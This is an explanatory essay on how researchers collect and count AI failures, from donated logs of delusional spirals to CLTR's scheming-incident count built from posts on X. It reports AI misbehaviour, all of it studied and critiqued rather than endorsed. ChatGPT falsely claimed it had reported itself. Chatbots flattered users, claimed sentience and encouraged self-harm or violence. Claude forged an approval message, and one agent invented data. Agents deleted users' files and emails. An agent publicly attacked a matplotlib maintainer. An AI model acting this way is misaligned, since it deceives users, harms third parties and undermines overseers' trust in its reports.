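Near the end of the three weeks, Brooks realised his discovery was worthless and demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he asked for proof, it claimed that phrases such as "I've been manipulated" automatically triggered a critical flag. It later told him that the conversation had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

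None of this was true. ChatGPT can't start a human review and, according to Adler, it can't see whether OpenAI's automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Nobody could have established this from the log alone. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, but he still found the replies so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained a new ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not. According to OpenAI's help site, users must report conversations themselves, either from the message or through a web form.

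Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the conversation. After several automated messages he reached a person, but the replies were mostly generic and included advice on changing the name ChatGPT called him. OpenAI later told Fortune that his conversation was with an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the product's responses to people in distress.

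Support staff who received only excerpts could easily have missed how serious the case was, because a single false promise looks like a slip. The full log shows that the chatbot repeated the promise after Brooks challenged it, and that this followed weeks of flattery. It also shows that his demand was sincere. A reader of the excerpt might instead suspect him of goading the chatbot into a dramatic scene. Adler could calculate percentages only because he had the whole conversation to sample from.

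### Nineteen donors and 391,562 messages

The largest study of donated logs so far is the Stanford-led *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026), which analysed 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. In a delusional spiral, as Stanford HAI describes it, a user presents a grandiose or paranoid idea and the model affirms it or helps build on it, without the resistance a friend or therapist would offer.

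The researchers recruited some participants through an online survey, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with approval from their ethics board. The survey asked what had happened and invited people to upload their logs, but every question was optional. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. With each person's consent, the project had identifiers removed before the researchers saw the logs. Brooks helped connect the researchers with participants. Relatives shared some of the logs, and one of the 19 participants had died by suicide.

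The team first read three complete logs and drew up 53 possible codes. A code is a label for one thing a message might do, such as express romantic interest or dismiss evidence against a belief. After several rounds of testing, 28 codes remained.

The researchers could not feasibly label every message by hand, so they used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each code, the model received a message and the three before it, then scored how well the message matched the code from 0 to 10. Most codes required a score of at least 7, and those about harm required at least 9.

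| What the message does | How often |
|---|---|
| The user shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| The chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| The chatbot gives the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| The chatbot restates what the user has said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |

The last row counts as sycophancy, or excessive agreement or flattery. The researchers report sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages, or more than 80% according to their introduction. Both figures overstate the flattery, because good listeners also restate what people tell them.

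Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Affectionate replies may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may be more likely to turn the conversation to romance. The researchers acknowledge that they found only a correlation.

They also looked at what ChatGPT and other chatbots wrote in the few messages after a user mentioned suicide or violence. After suicidal messages, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. After violent messages, they discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. One passage gives the rate of encouraging violence as 17%, possibly by confusing it with the rate of discouragement.

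### How far to trust the labels

To check Gemini's work, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, 20 for each code. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.566 between Gemini and the majority of three human annotators, and 0.613 among the humans. This comparison slightly favors Gemini because a majority of three varies less than one person's opinion. The humans also often disagreed, which is expected for questions such as whether a message shows delusional thinking.

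Gemini's mistakes were mostly applying a code where human readers would not. Half of the 560 messages were ones it had already flagged, and the other half were random. In the random half, the human majority applied the code to 25 of 280 messages and Gemini applied it to 49, almost twice as many. The 15.5% and 21.2% could therefore be well above what human readers would have found. Ten random messages per code are too few to correct either figure.

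Agreement also varied widely between codes. One code covers chatbots that misrepresent their abilities, as ChatGPT did when it told Brooks it had reported itself. For this code, kappa between Gemini and the humans was 0.08, barely better than chance, so the study can't give a reliable rate for the failure that Adler exposed.

Some mistakes probably came from the short context. Gemini received only three earlier messages, so it could mistake a line of fiction for a real belief if the user had set up the story an hour before. The researchers report that getting it to separate role-play from sincere statements took many rounds of revision. For the most sensitive codes, two of them read every message Gemini had flagged, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. These counts are much more trustworthy, though they leave out any messages that Gemini missed.

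### What the figures can support

The study is strong evidence that these things happened, often at great length and with several people. It can't show how common they are among chatbot users, because people joined it after suffering harm. The researchers also excluded logs without signs of delusions, which is why delusions appear in all 19.

Two of the 19 participants supplied 48% of the messages, and the smallest log had only 125. Percentages of all messages therefore disproportionately reflect those two people. For their chart of broad categories, the researchers instead averaged across participants, which gives each person equal weight.

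The study had no comparison group of people who used chatbots heavily and came to no harm, so it can't show whether claims of sentience are typical of spirals or of long conversations in general. Because many of the logs cover more than a year, the researchers might be able to compare each person's ordinary chats with the later ones, as Brooks could with his.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives a better sense of how common such problems are. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions, and found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand. This is compatible with the Stanford figures because the paper covers a different chatbot, counts conversations instead of messages, and includes users who had no such problems.

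### Checking a log against events outside it

Most of what happens in a delusional spiral takes place in the chat, so outsiders need other evidence that the log is genuine and that the user meant what they wrote. Journalists had investigated some of the Stanford cases before referring the participants to the researchers, and their reporting confirmed real-life events that the logs described. These events are good corroboration because they involved other people. For example, Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Brooks emailed safety officials across North America about his discovery. The dates on the officials' copies of those emails should match the dates in his log.

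Interviews are a weaker check. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Several said they had moved from practical tasks to emotional support or grand theories, and some had lost sleep and money. Moore and colleagues write that many of their participants gave interviews and that the accounts agree with the logs. But a person who had altered a log would presumably tell the same story in an interview. Members of a support group may also have picked up each other's explanations, though joining a group can't change the messages they had already typed.

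Medical records can reveal possible causes that chat logs omit. For the case report *You're Not Crazy*, Joseph Pierre and colleagues read a patient's chat logs alongside her hospital history. The chatbot had encouraged her delusions, but she had also been short of sleep and was taking prescription stimulants. Her psychosis returned three months later, after she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted the stimulants and kept using chatbots. Someone with only the logs might have blamed the chatbot alone. The Stanford team had no official diagnoses for its participants, so it could not rule out such causes.

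### Testing newer models on old logs

Researchers can reuse donated logs. In August 2026, the Stanford team published *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which replays logs from 18 participants, apparently the same collection, to newer models. Each test gives a model up to 20 messages from a real conversation, ending with one from the user, and the model writes the next reply. The next test returns to the original transcript, so the model never builds on its own answers.

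All the models produced fewer delusional, flattering or harmful replies than the original transcripts contained. GPT-4o, which had produced most of the original replies, also did much better in the replay, so the drop doesn't measure how much chatbots have improved. One reason for the drop is that the researchers had chosen harmful stretches of conversation, and a second reply from the same model will usually be milder than one selected for being bad. The replay also lacked the system prompt and memory that ChatGPT had used. The fair comparison for a new model is therefore with GPT-4o's replies in the replay.

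GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies more often, and discouraged violence less often, when it received more of the conversation. A donor who sends only the worst page may therefore give researchers a milder test than the whole log would.

### How to donate a log

The SPIRALS group at Stanford, which ran the study, still invites people to describe harmful experiences with chatbots, and including transcripts is optional. A donor could follow the same steps with any research team, and a support or creative group could follow them on its members' behalf.

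1. Find out who will be responsible. The donor needs the name of one custodian, the institution behind that person, and the person who would take over if they left. A university study should also have an ethics board that donors can contact.

2. Send the provider's own export, and keep an untouched copy. In the Stanford study, the eight participants who sent PDF or Word files left the researchers unable to tell which model they had used. The donor should take unrelated private chats out of the copy they send and record how many they removed and why. A few ordinary chats are worth keeping in for comparison.

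3. Remove identifiers before the researchers see the log. A trusted group can do this, as the Human Line Project did, and hold the list that connects names to files. The Stanford team ran its own software as well, which replaced names, emails and phone numbers with invented ones. Someone may still be able to identify the donor from what remains.

4. Give separate answers on separate uses. Agreeing to a count of messages doesn't mean agreeing to see one's own words in print. Moore and colleagues are not releasing the full logs, but their paper quotes intimate messages and summarises each participant's story, which a relative might recognise. The donor should also decide whether other teams and later studies may use the log.

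5. Ask where the text will go. To label the messages, the Stanford team had Google's model process them, and the replays used models from several companies. The study also received a gift and free use of models from OpenAI, whose product supplied most of the conversations. The researchers disclosed this, and nothing in the results suggests that it softened them, but a donor who is suing OpenAI would want to know in advance.

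6. Agree on how withdrawal works. The custodian can delete a log only if someone can still tell which file belongs to the donor, so the list of names has to last as long as the right to withdraw. Nobody can remove a log from results that are already in print.

7. Set an end date. Five years would leave time for tests on later models. After that, the custodian either deletes the log or asks the donor again.

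8. Tell the researchers what the log leaves out. This includes missing conversations, other chatbots, lack of sleep, medication, and any lawsuit or payment connected with the story. Donors who are in a legal dispute should talk to their lawyer first, because a court may be able to order researchers to hand over what they hold.

A completed agreement can be short. This one is invented:

> Dr Lind of Northgate University holds this log until 31 December 2031, and Dr Amari takes over if she leaves. Their team of four may read it on the university's computers and may publish counts. They will ask me before printing any quotation. No outside company's model may process the text. Until 1 March 2027 I can withdraw through my support group, which holds the list of names, and the team will then leave my log out of its results. If I withdraw later, the team deletes the log but keeps results it has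 already published.

Four people can't read hundreds of thousands of messages, so with outside models banned, the team would need to run an open-weight model on its own machines. That model may label the messages less accurately than an outside one. A donor with a very long log might accept outside processing once identifiers are removed.

### Other ways to collect conversations

Researchers who study social media already use donation software. Port, an open-source tool that Laura Boeschoten and colleagues described in 2023, runs in the donor's browser. The donor opens an export from a platform, the software extracts only the data the study needs, and the donor can inspect the result and delete parts before sending anything. This approach suits questions such as how many hours a day people chat. It works less well for studying a delusional spiral, where researchers may not know which parts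 matter until they read the whole log.

For the open dataset WildChat (2024), Wenting Zhao and colleagues collected a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Anyone can download the main public version, but it leaves out conversations flagged as toxic.

| Source | What people agreed to | What researchers receive | Main weakness for studying failures |
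|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford study | Research on their own logs | Long logs from people who report harm | Few participants, no comparison group and no public access to the full text |
| Port | A selection they can inspect before sending | Only the data the study asks for | May lose the context of a failure |
| WildChat | Collection in return for free access | Many ordinary conversations | Users knew about the collection, and the public version lacks the worst content |
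| ShareChat | Making a share link, but not this research | Conversations people chose to share | Selected by users, with doubtful consent |

Open datasets could provide part of the comparison that the Stanford study lacks. A team could apply the study's 28 codes to long WildChat conversations and see how often the chatbot claims to be sentient. The comparison would be imperfect because the models and users differ, but a large difference in rates would still be informative. The Stanford team has published its codes and labelling software, so other researchers could try this without seeing the donated logs.

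Providers have far better data than any of these collections. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI can use reasoning models to find unexpected failures from users' responses. Outsiders can't check such work without access to the conversations behind it. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers through secure repositories, and to include borderline cases in which nobody reported any harm. Donated logs will rarely include such cases, because people seldom offer a log to a study of harm unless they already believe a chatbot has harmed them.

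## Counting failures from publicly posted transcripts

The Stanford researchers had detailed logs, but from only 19 people. Public posts are a far bigger source, because people post screenshots of AI failures every day and researchers can search millions of posts with software instead of recruiting donors. In March 2026, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank in London, published a count of incidents based on posts on X. It found 698 in five months, with almost five times as many in the last month as in the first. Newspapers repeated both figures, often without explaining what CLTR had counted.

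### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

In the study for CLTR, Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A goal is misaligned if it differs from what the user or developer intends, and the pursuit is covert if the system hides its actions. Earlier evidence of scheming came mostly from experiments, and critics such as Summerfield and colleagues had objected that the experimenters' scenarios encouraged the behaviour. That objection largely doesn't apply to posts about ordinary use.

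The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post qualified if it mentioned AI, included either a word linked to scheming or an expression of alarm, and had an image or a share link. These terms were very broad. The scheming words included "glitch", "problem" and "plan", and the expressions of alarm included "yikes" and the skull emoji.

| Stage | Method | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Keyword search of X | 3,391,950 posts |
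| First screening | A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 read each post and its images, and gave it 0 to 9 points | 895 posts with at least 5 points |
| Removing duplicates | Software and a review grouped posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

The first model was instructed to keep doubtful posts, so the 183,420 posts were only candidates. The second was instructed to choose the lower score in doubtful cases, and it scored about one candidate in 205 at 5 or higher.

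A score of 5 means that the post has clear evidence of misalignment or covertness and that an ordinary explanation is less plausible, but the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor, or the credibility in doubt. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the minimum to be counted. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. With a minimum of 6, the total would have been 182.

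CLTR calls the 698 incidents "scheming-related", a much wider term than "scheming". It covers behaviour that resembles scheming, could lead to it or might help researchers understand it. Misalignment alone is enough, so an agent that deletes files against instructions without hiding it still counts.

Some examples come close to scheming in the strict sense. In one, Claude wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, released the site, and then claimed that the user had written the message. Others look more like incompetence. When a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, it deleted everything on the user's D: drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that poor understanding of instructions could explain many of the most harmful cases, and that scheming is hard to establish in any single case.

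### Checks for fakes, exaggeration and ordinary errors

The researchers relied mainly on instructions to the scoring model. To reduce the number of fakes, they told it to mark down jokes, memes, scams and advertising. They also told it to mark down posts where the user might have misread the situation or the prompt might have produced the behaviour. If it couldn't tell whether a case was scheming or an ordinary error, it was told to assume the latter. Jailbreaks normally scored 0, and the researchers left out behaviour that the scoring model identified as coming from an experiment.

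These rules probably removed many worthless posts. But a model given only a post can be used only to check whether the post is plausible, and a competent forger can make a plausible screenshot. The researchers looked into the background of some incidents, but they suggest contacting the people who posted as a further step, so they presumably did not do this routinely.

The model didn't always follow its instructions either. It was supposed to give a score of 0 to any post without a transcript, but one of the published examples, about an agent that released malicious software packages, has no transcript. The researchers acknowledge this and explain that the post seemed to show a genuine email exchange with a security expert.

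Several examples also depend on what the AI system wrote after the user confronted it. One agent "admitted" that it had recommended a design because the design would keep it in charge. Another had invented data to make a repair look successful, and wrote that it had done so because it wanted the user to stop being angry. The user could check whether the data were invented, but the only evidence for the motive is the agent's own text.

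To test the scoring, the researchers chose 52 posts, some with examples of each behaviour they had found and some without. Two experts scored the posts, and then nine language models scored each post three times. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus.

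The model's higher figure doesn't show that it judged better than the experts, because a consensus is easier to match than one person's scores, as in the Stanford study. Opus 4.6 was also the best of nine on these same 52 posts, so luck may have raised its figure a little.

A more serious problem is that very few posts in the real data contain good evidence. Suppose the model gives at least 5 points to one in 500 posts that deserve fewer. Even if all 52 test posts deserved fewer than 5, one run would have a 90% chance of showing no such mistake. Across 183,420 posts, however, the same error rate would produce about 370 false reports, or roughly 40% of the 895. Nobody knows the true error rate, and 52 posts are too few to estimate it.

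### Removing duplicates

Software first grouped posts with similar summaries, reducing 895 posts to 809 groups. It then merged groups that shared a product and an action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data", if the posts were no more than 60 days apart and their text was at least slightly similar. This left 690 groups. Finally, every group with three or more posts was reviewed, and some were split and others merged, bringing the total to 698. The paper calls this review manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it, so the model seems to have done at least part of the work.

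The method worked well on the most popular story, in which an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. It reduced 112 posts about the story to one incident.

The software had put five posts about Replit into one group, but the review split them into five incidents when they should probably have been counted as one. Two of the posts describe the deletion of a database with more than 1,200 executive records during a freeze. This is clearly Jason Lemkin's case, which happened in July 2025, three months before the study period began. Two more describe a single wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of destructive actions by several agents.

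This adds only about four to the total, but nobody reviewed the groups with just two posts, so there may be other errors of both kinds. Someone who posts about an old failure can help prevent these errors by giving the date it happened and linking to the first report.

### The matplotlib agent

The evidence for the only incident with 8 points is much stronger than a screenshot. In February 2026, an agent built with OpenClaw, a free framework for running personal AI agents, proposed a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that attacked him and accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice. It also resubmitted its code under a different persona.

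Shambaugh described the incident on his own blog. The agent's owner later published its system prompt, which, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, was not explicitly designed to cause such behaviour. The two accounts cover different parts of the incident, since Shambaugh knew what the agent had done to him and the owner knew what instructions it had received. The proposed change and the agent's blog post were also public, so other people didn't have to rely on either person's memory of them.

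The owner's account deserves some caution, because the owner has an obvious reason to show that the attack wasn't their idea. A prompt can encourage a combative personality without mentioning blog posts, and the owner could have given other instructions during the session. The full session file would show whether they did. The researchers write that the evidence "appears to indicate" misalignment rather than malicious prompting, which seems about right.

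The incident also shows that "scheming-related" covers more than scheming. The agent published its attack for anyone to read, so the attack itself was hardly covert. The paper lists the case under "strategic misalignment", which means taking several steps towards a goal the user did not intend. Its table classes this category as scheming-related behaviour, not scheming.

### What could explain the fivefold rise?

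CLTR counted 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study and 319 in the last 32, 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening grew only by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction grew by a factor of 1.3. The researchers' statistical tests make chance a very unlikely explanation for the difference, but they can't show whether the models had become worse, because several other things also changed.

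One factor that could raise the count is the number of people using agents. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, according to the paper, so it could have contributed little or nothing to the first month's count. Several more capable coding models followed over the winter. If five times as many people give an agent access to their email and files, the number of incidents could rise fivefold even if each agent misbehaves no more often than before.

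The 1.7-fold rise in screened posts doesn't correct for this. More than 99% of those posts scored below 5, so their number mostly reflects how much people talked about AI trouble. Agent use could easily have grown faster than that. A useful first check would be to leave OpenClaw out of the count and see how much of the rise remains.

Posting habits may also have changed. The share of screened posts scoring 5 or more rose from about 0.2% to 0.6%, which could reflect more real failures or people learning to attach better evidence. Coding agents make it easy to capture evidence, since the command and its result are often on the screen together.

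Viral stories can also raise the count after duplicates are removed. Treating 112 posts about deleted emails as one incident corrects for repetition, but not for readers who remember a similar problem of their own and post about it for the first time.

CLTR has since turned the project into an ongoing service, the Loss of Control Observatory, and its later figures make it harder to believe that the models are steadily getting worse. According to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the count reached a high of 10.5 incidents a day in March. It fell to 158 incidents in June, or about 5 a day, then rose to 306 in July, and the average for the 30 days to 7 August was a new high of 11.3 a day. If the count measured the models' tendency to misbehave, that tendency would have roughly halved by June and almost doubled a month later. A new model could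 cause a sudden jump, but changes in use and attention seem at least as likely. The July figure coincided with news of a hacking campaign by hundreds of AI agents, and Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) mentions both. Such news could make users quicker to recognise and post their own cases.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept most of these objections. They write that better models, wider use, changed reporting or a greater tendency to scheme could each explain the rise, and that their method can't reliably track that tendency. They still consider the data useful, because a single authentic post is enough to show that a behaviour known from experiments also happens in ordinary use, and governments and companies can use a sudden spike to decide where to look. The existing incident databases had recorded only a small fraction of these cases.

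They compare their count with Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients can report suspected reactions to medicines. The medicines regulator can't confirm every report but can still learn from many of them together. The comparison is a strong reason to collect the posts, but it gives little support for reading the 4.9-fold rise as a trend in the models, because the regulator warns against using Yellow Card reports to work out how common a side effect is.

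Drug reports also show how strongly attention can affect a count. New Zealand had received 14 reports of reactions to a thyroid medicine in 30 years. After the manufacturer changed the tablet's inactive ingredients in 2007, more than 1,400 reports arrived within 18 months, as Kate Faasse and colleagues described in the *BMJ* in 2009. The active ingredient was the same, and much of the increase followed media coverage. Many of those patients surely felt ill, but the number of reports was a poor measure of the new tablets' effects.

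A medicines regulator can compare reports with the number of prescriptions, but CLTR has no equivalent figure for AI agents. The companies that run the models do, and even a monthly total of agent sessions would help show whether the rise from 65 to 319 was faster than the growth in use.

### How the result changed in retelling

The first change came in the paper's own abstract, which describes the 183,420 screened posts as "transcripts". Every post had an image or a share link, but an image can be a meme or a headline rather than a transcript. Elsewhere, the paper more accurately describes the posts as reports that "may or may not be credible".

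News reports repeated the abstract's version. In the Fortune article *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, Rogelberg (2026) described an analysis of 180,000 transcripts of user interactions and wrote that CLTR had found such misbehaviour to be "widespread". The posts came from a search for trouble, so dividing 698 by 180,000 does not give a failure rate. A reader could easily assume that it does, and that researchers had examined 180,000 ordinary conversations and found trouble in about 0.4% of them.

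MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* printed "over 18,000" instead of over 180,000, both below the headline and in the text. With that figure, the same mistaken division would give about 4%, ten times as much. The article also dropped the word "related" and called the cases "incidents of scheming", although it explained that misalignment alone could qualify.

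News coverage also changed the matplotlib case. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that the agent had shamed "its human controller" and accused "its user" of insecurity, but Shambaugh, the target, was neither. The error makes an attack on a stranger look like a rebellion against the agent's owner, and it hides that someone else was responsible for the agent. Briefly's *Number of AI chatbots ignoring human instructions increasing, study says* has almost the same sentence about a "human controller", so the two outlets probably took it from an earlier news story and are not independent sources.

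Small errors also appeared in IT之家's August article. The headline gives the increase from June to July as 93.76%, while the text correctly gives 93.67%. The headline also dates all 1,664 incidents to 2026, but the text gives that number as the total identified by 9 August, without a starting date.

One sentence could have reported the original result accurately: "A language model reviewed posts on X that mentioned AI and some kind of trouble, and picked out 895 with fairly good evidence of misbehaviour, which described about 698 separate incidents."

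### Failures that users never post

CLTR counts a failure only if someone notices it, thinks it worth reporting, has an account on X, saves a picture or link, and is free to share it. Professional developers often can't share logs because of confidentiality, yet most of this year's cases came from software developers using AI at work, according to Eastern Eye.

Differences in how often users notice and post failures can distort comparisons. In a made-up example, agents delete the wrong files 10,000 times and chatbots give wrong tax advice 10,000 times. Users notice 90% of the deletions and post one in 100 of those, which makes 90 posts. They notice only 5% of the bad advice and post one in 500 of those, which makes one post. Counting posts would make deletions look 90 times as common, although both failures happened equally often.

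In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied a random sample of 100,000 conversations from the English-language part of WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people given free access. They did not select conversations for containing failures, but before sampling they removed immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. They call a failure invisible if something went wrong but the user gave no overt sign of a problem.

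Language models labelled the conversations in two stages. Three models marked each turn with signals, such as the user expressing frustration or the chatbot acknowledging a correction. Claude Opus 4.6 then received a short report of those signals, but not the conversation, and decided whether there had been a failure and whether it was visible.

| Type of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
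|---|---|---|
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |
| All failures | 62,557 | 100% |

These figures come from the paper's latest version and imply that 63% of the conversations failed in some way, which is a very high share even for the older models in WildChat. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the labels in a test on 10,000 conversations, but two models that read the same short report are likely to agree. Potts and Sudhof read transcripts themselves to develop the categories, but their agreement figures are only between the two models, so they don't show how often a person would have called the same conversation a failure.

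The 79% of failures classed as "invisible" includes any that users noticed but didn't complain about in the conversation. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so there was no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the invisible share of failures fell to 50%. The most common type was the "walkaway", where the user abruptly left. Some of those users may have spotted the mistake, closed the window and posted a screenshot.

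In another common type, the "confidence trap", the chatbot gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. As long as users believe the answer, they have no reason to post it. We can't use the paper to estimate how many such failures CLTR missed, because ordinary wrong answers aren't scheming-related and CLTR wouldn't have counted them. But the paper does show that a collection based on complaints can miss a large share of failures.

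Among the ten most common subjects, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, which fits CLTR's experience. Potts and Sudhof suggest that code is easy to verify and that its users are often experts who object to mistakes. Along with developers' heavy use of agents, this probably helps explain why they supply so many of the posts.

Potts and Sudhof also tested whether newer models fail in the same way by having four of them answer the prompts from 2,000 single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were invisible. The drop is encouraging, though the answers Opus 4.6 graded included its own. The finding about invisibility means much less because the users could not reply to the new answers.

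Sometimes the person harmed never sees the log. Eastern Eye describes an OpenClaw agent that removed another gym member from the waiting list for a popular class to give its user the place. The case became known because the user knew what the agent had done. The other member probably had no way to tell that an AI agent was involved.

Scheming is also hard to count this way because users can't report a deception they don't notice. If models became better at hiding what they do, the number of posts could fall while the problem grew. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest watching for more sophisticated concealment, as a warning that users may soon be unable to detect scheming.

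### Smaller collections with closer checks

RealHarm, which Pierre Le Jeune and colleagues at the AI testing company Giskard released in 2025, is small enough for people to read every case. It contains several dozen harmful conversations drawn from publicly reported incidents. The researchers classified each one by type of harm and cause, and made a corrected version in which the chatbot behaves acceptably. They then tested existing safety filters on the conversations and found that the filters would have missed many of the failures.

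This is a better use of the material than counting it, because the test requires real examples of failures but doesn't depend on how often they happen. Other people can also read the conversations and disagree with a label, which is hardly practical with 183,420 posts.

Checking by hand doesn't remove the selection bias. Le Jeune and colleagues found that reputational damage was the most common harm to the organisations running the chatbots. That may reflect how the incidents were collected as much as how chatbots fail, because an incident that reaches the public has usually embarrassed someone already. Giskard also sells products for finding such failures, which is relevant to its results on other companies' filters.

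*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, takes a similar approach to agents. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. It scores each case separately for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Twenty-five of the cases involve some of both. Separate scores avoid the confusion in the matplotlib case, where an agent went much too far but did so in public.

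CLTR could combine the two approaches by picking 50 of its 698 incidents at random, asking the people who posted them for the session file or a share link, and having two reviewers decide whether each case holds up. If 40 did, the 95% confidence interval for the share that hold up would be about 67% to 89%. Some people wouldn't reply and some logs would be gone, so the report would have to count those cases separately. Readers would still get a rough idea of how many of the 698 to believe, and the check would take perhaps a few weeks.
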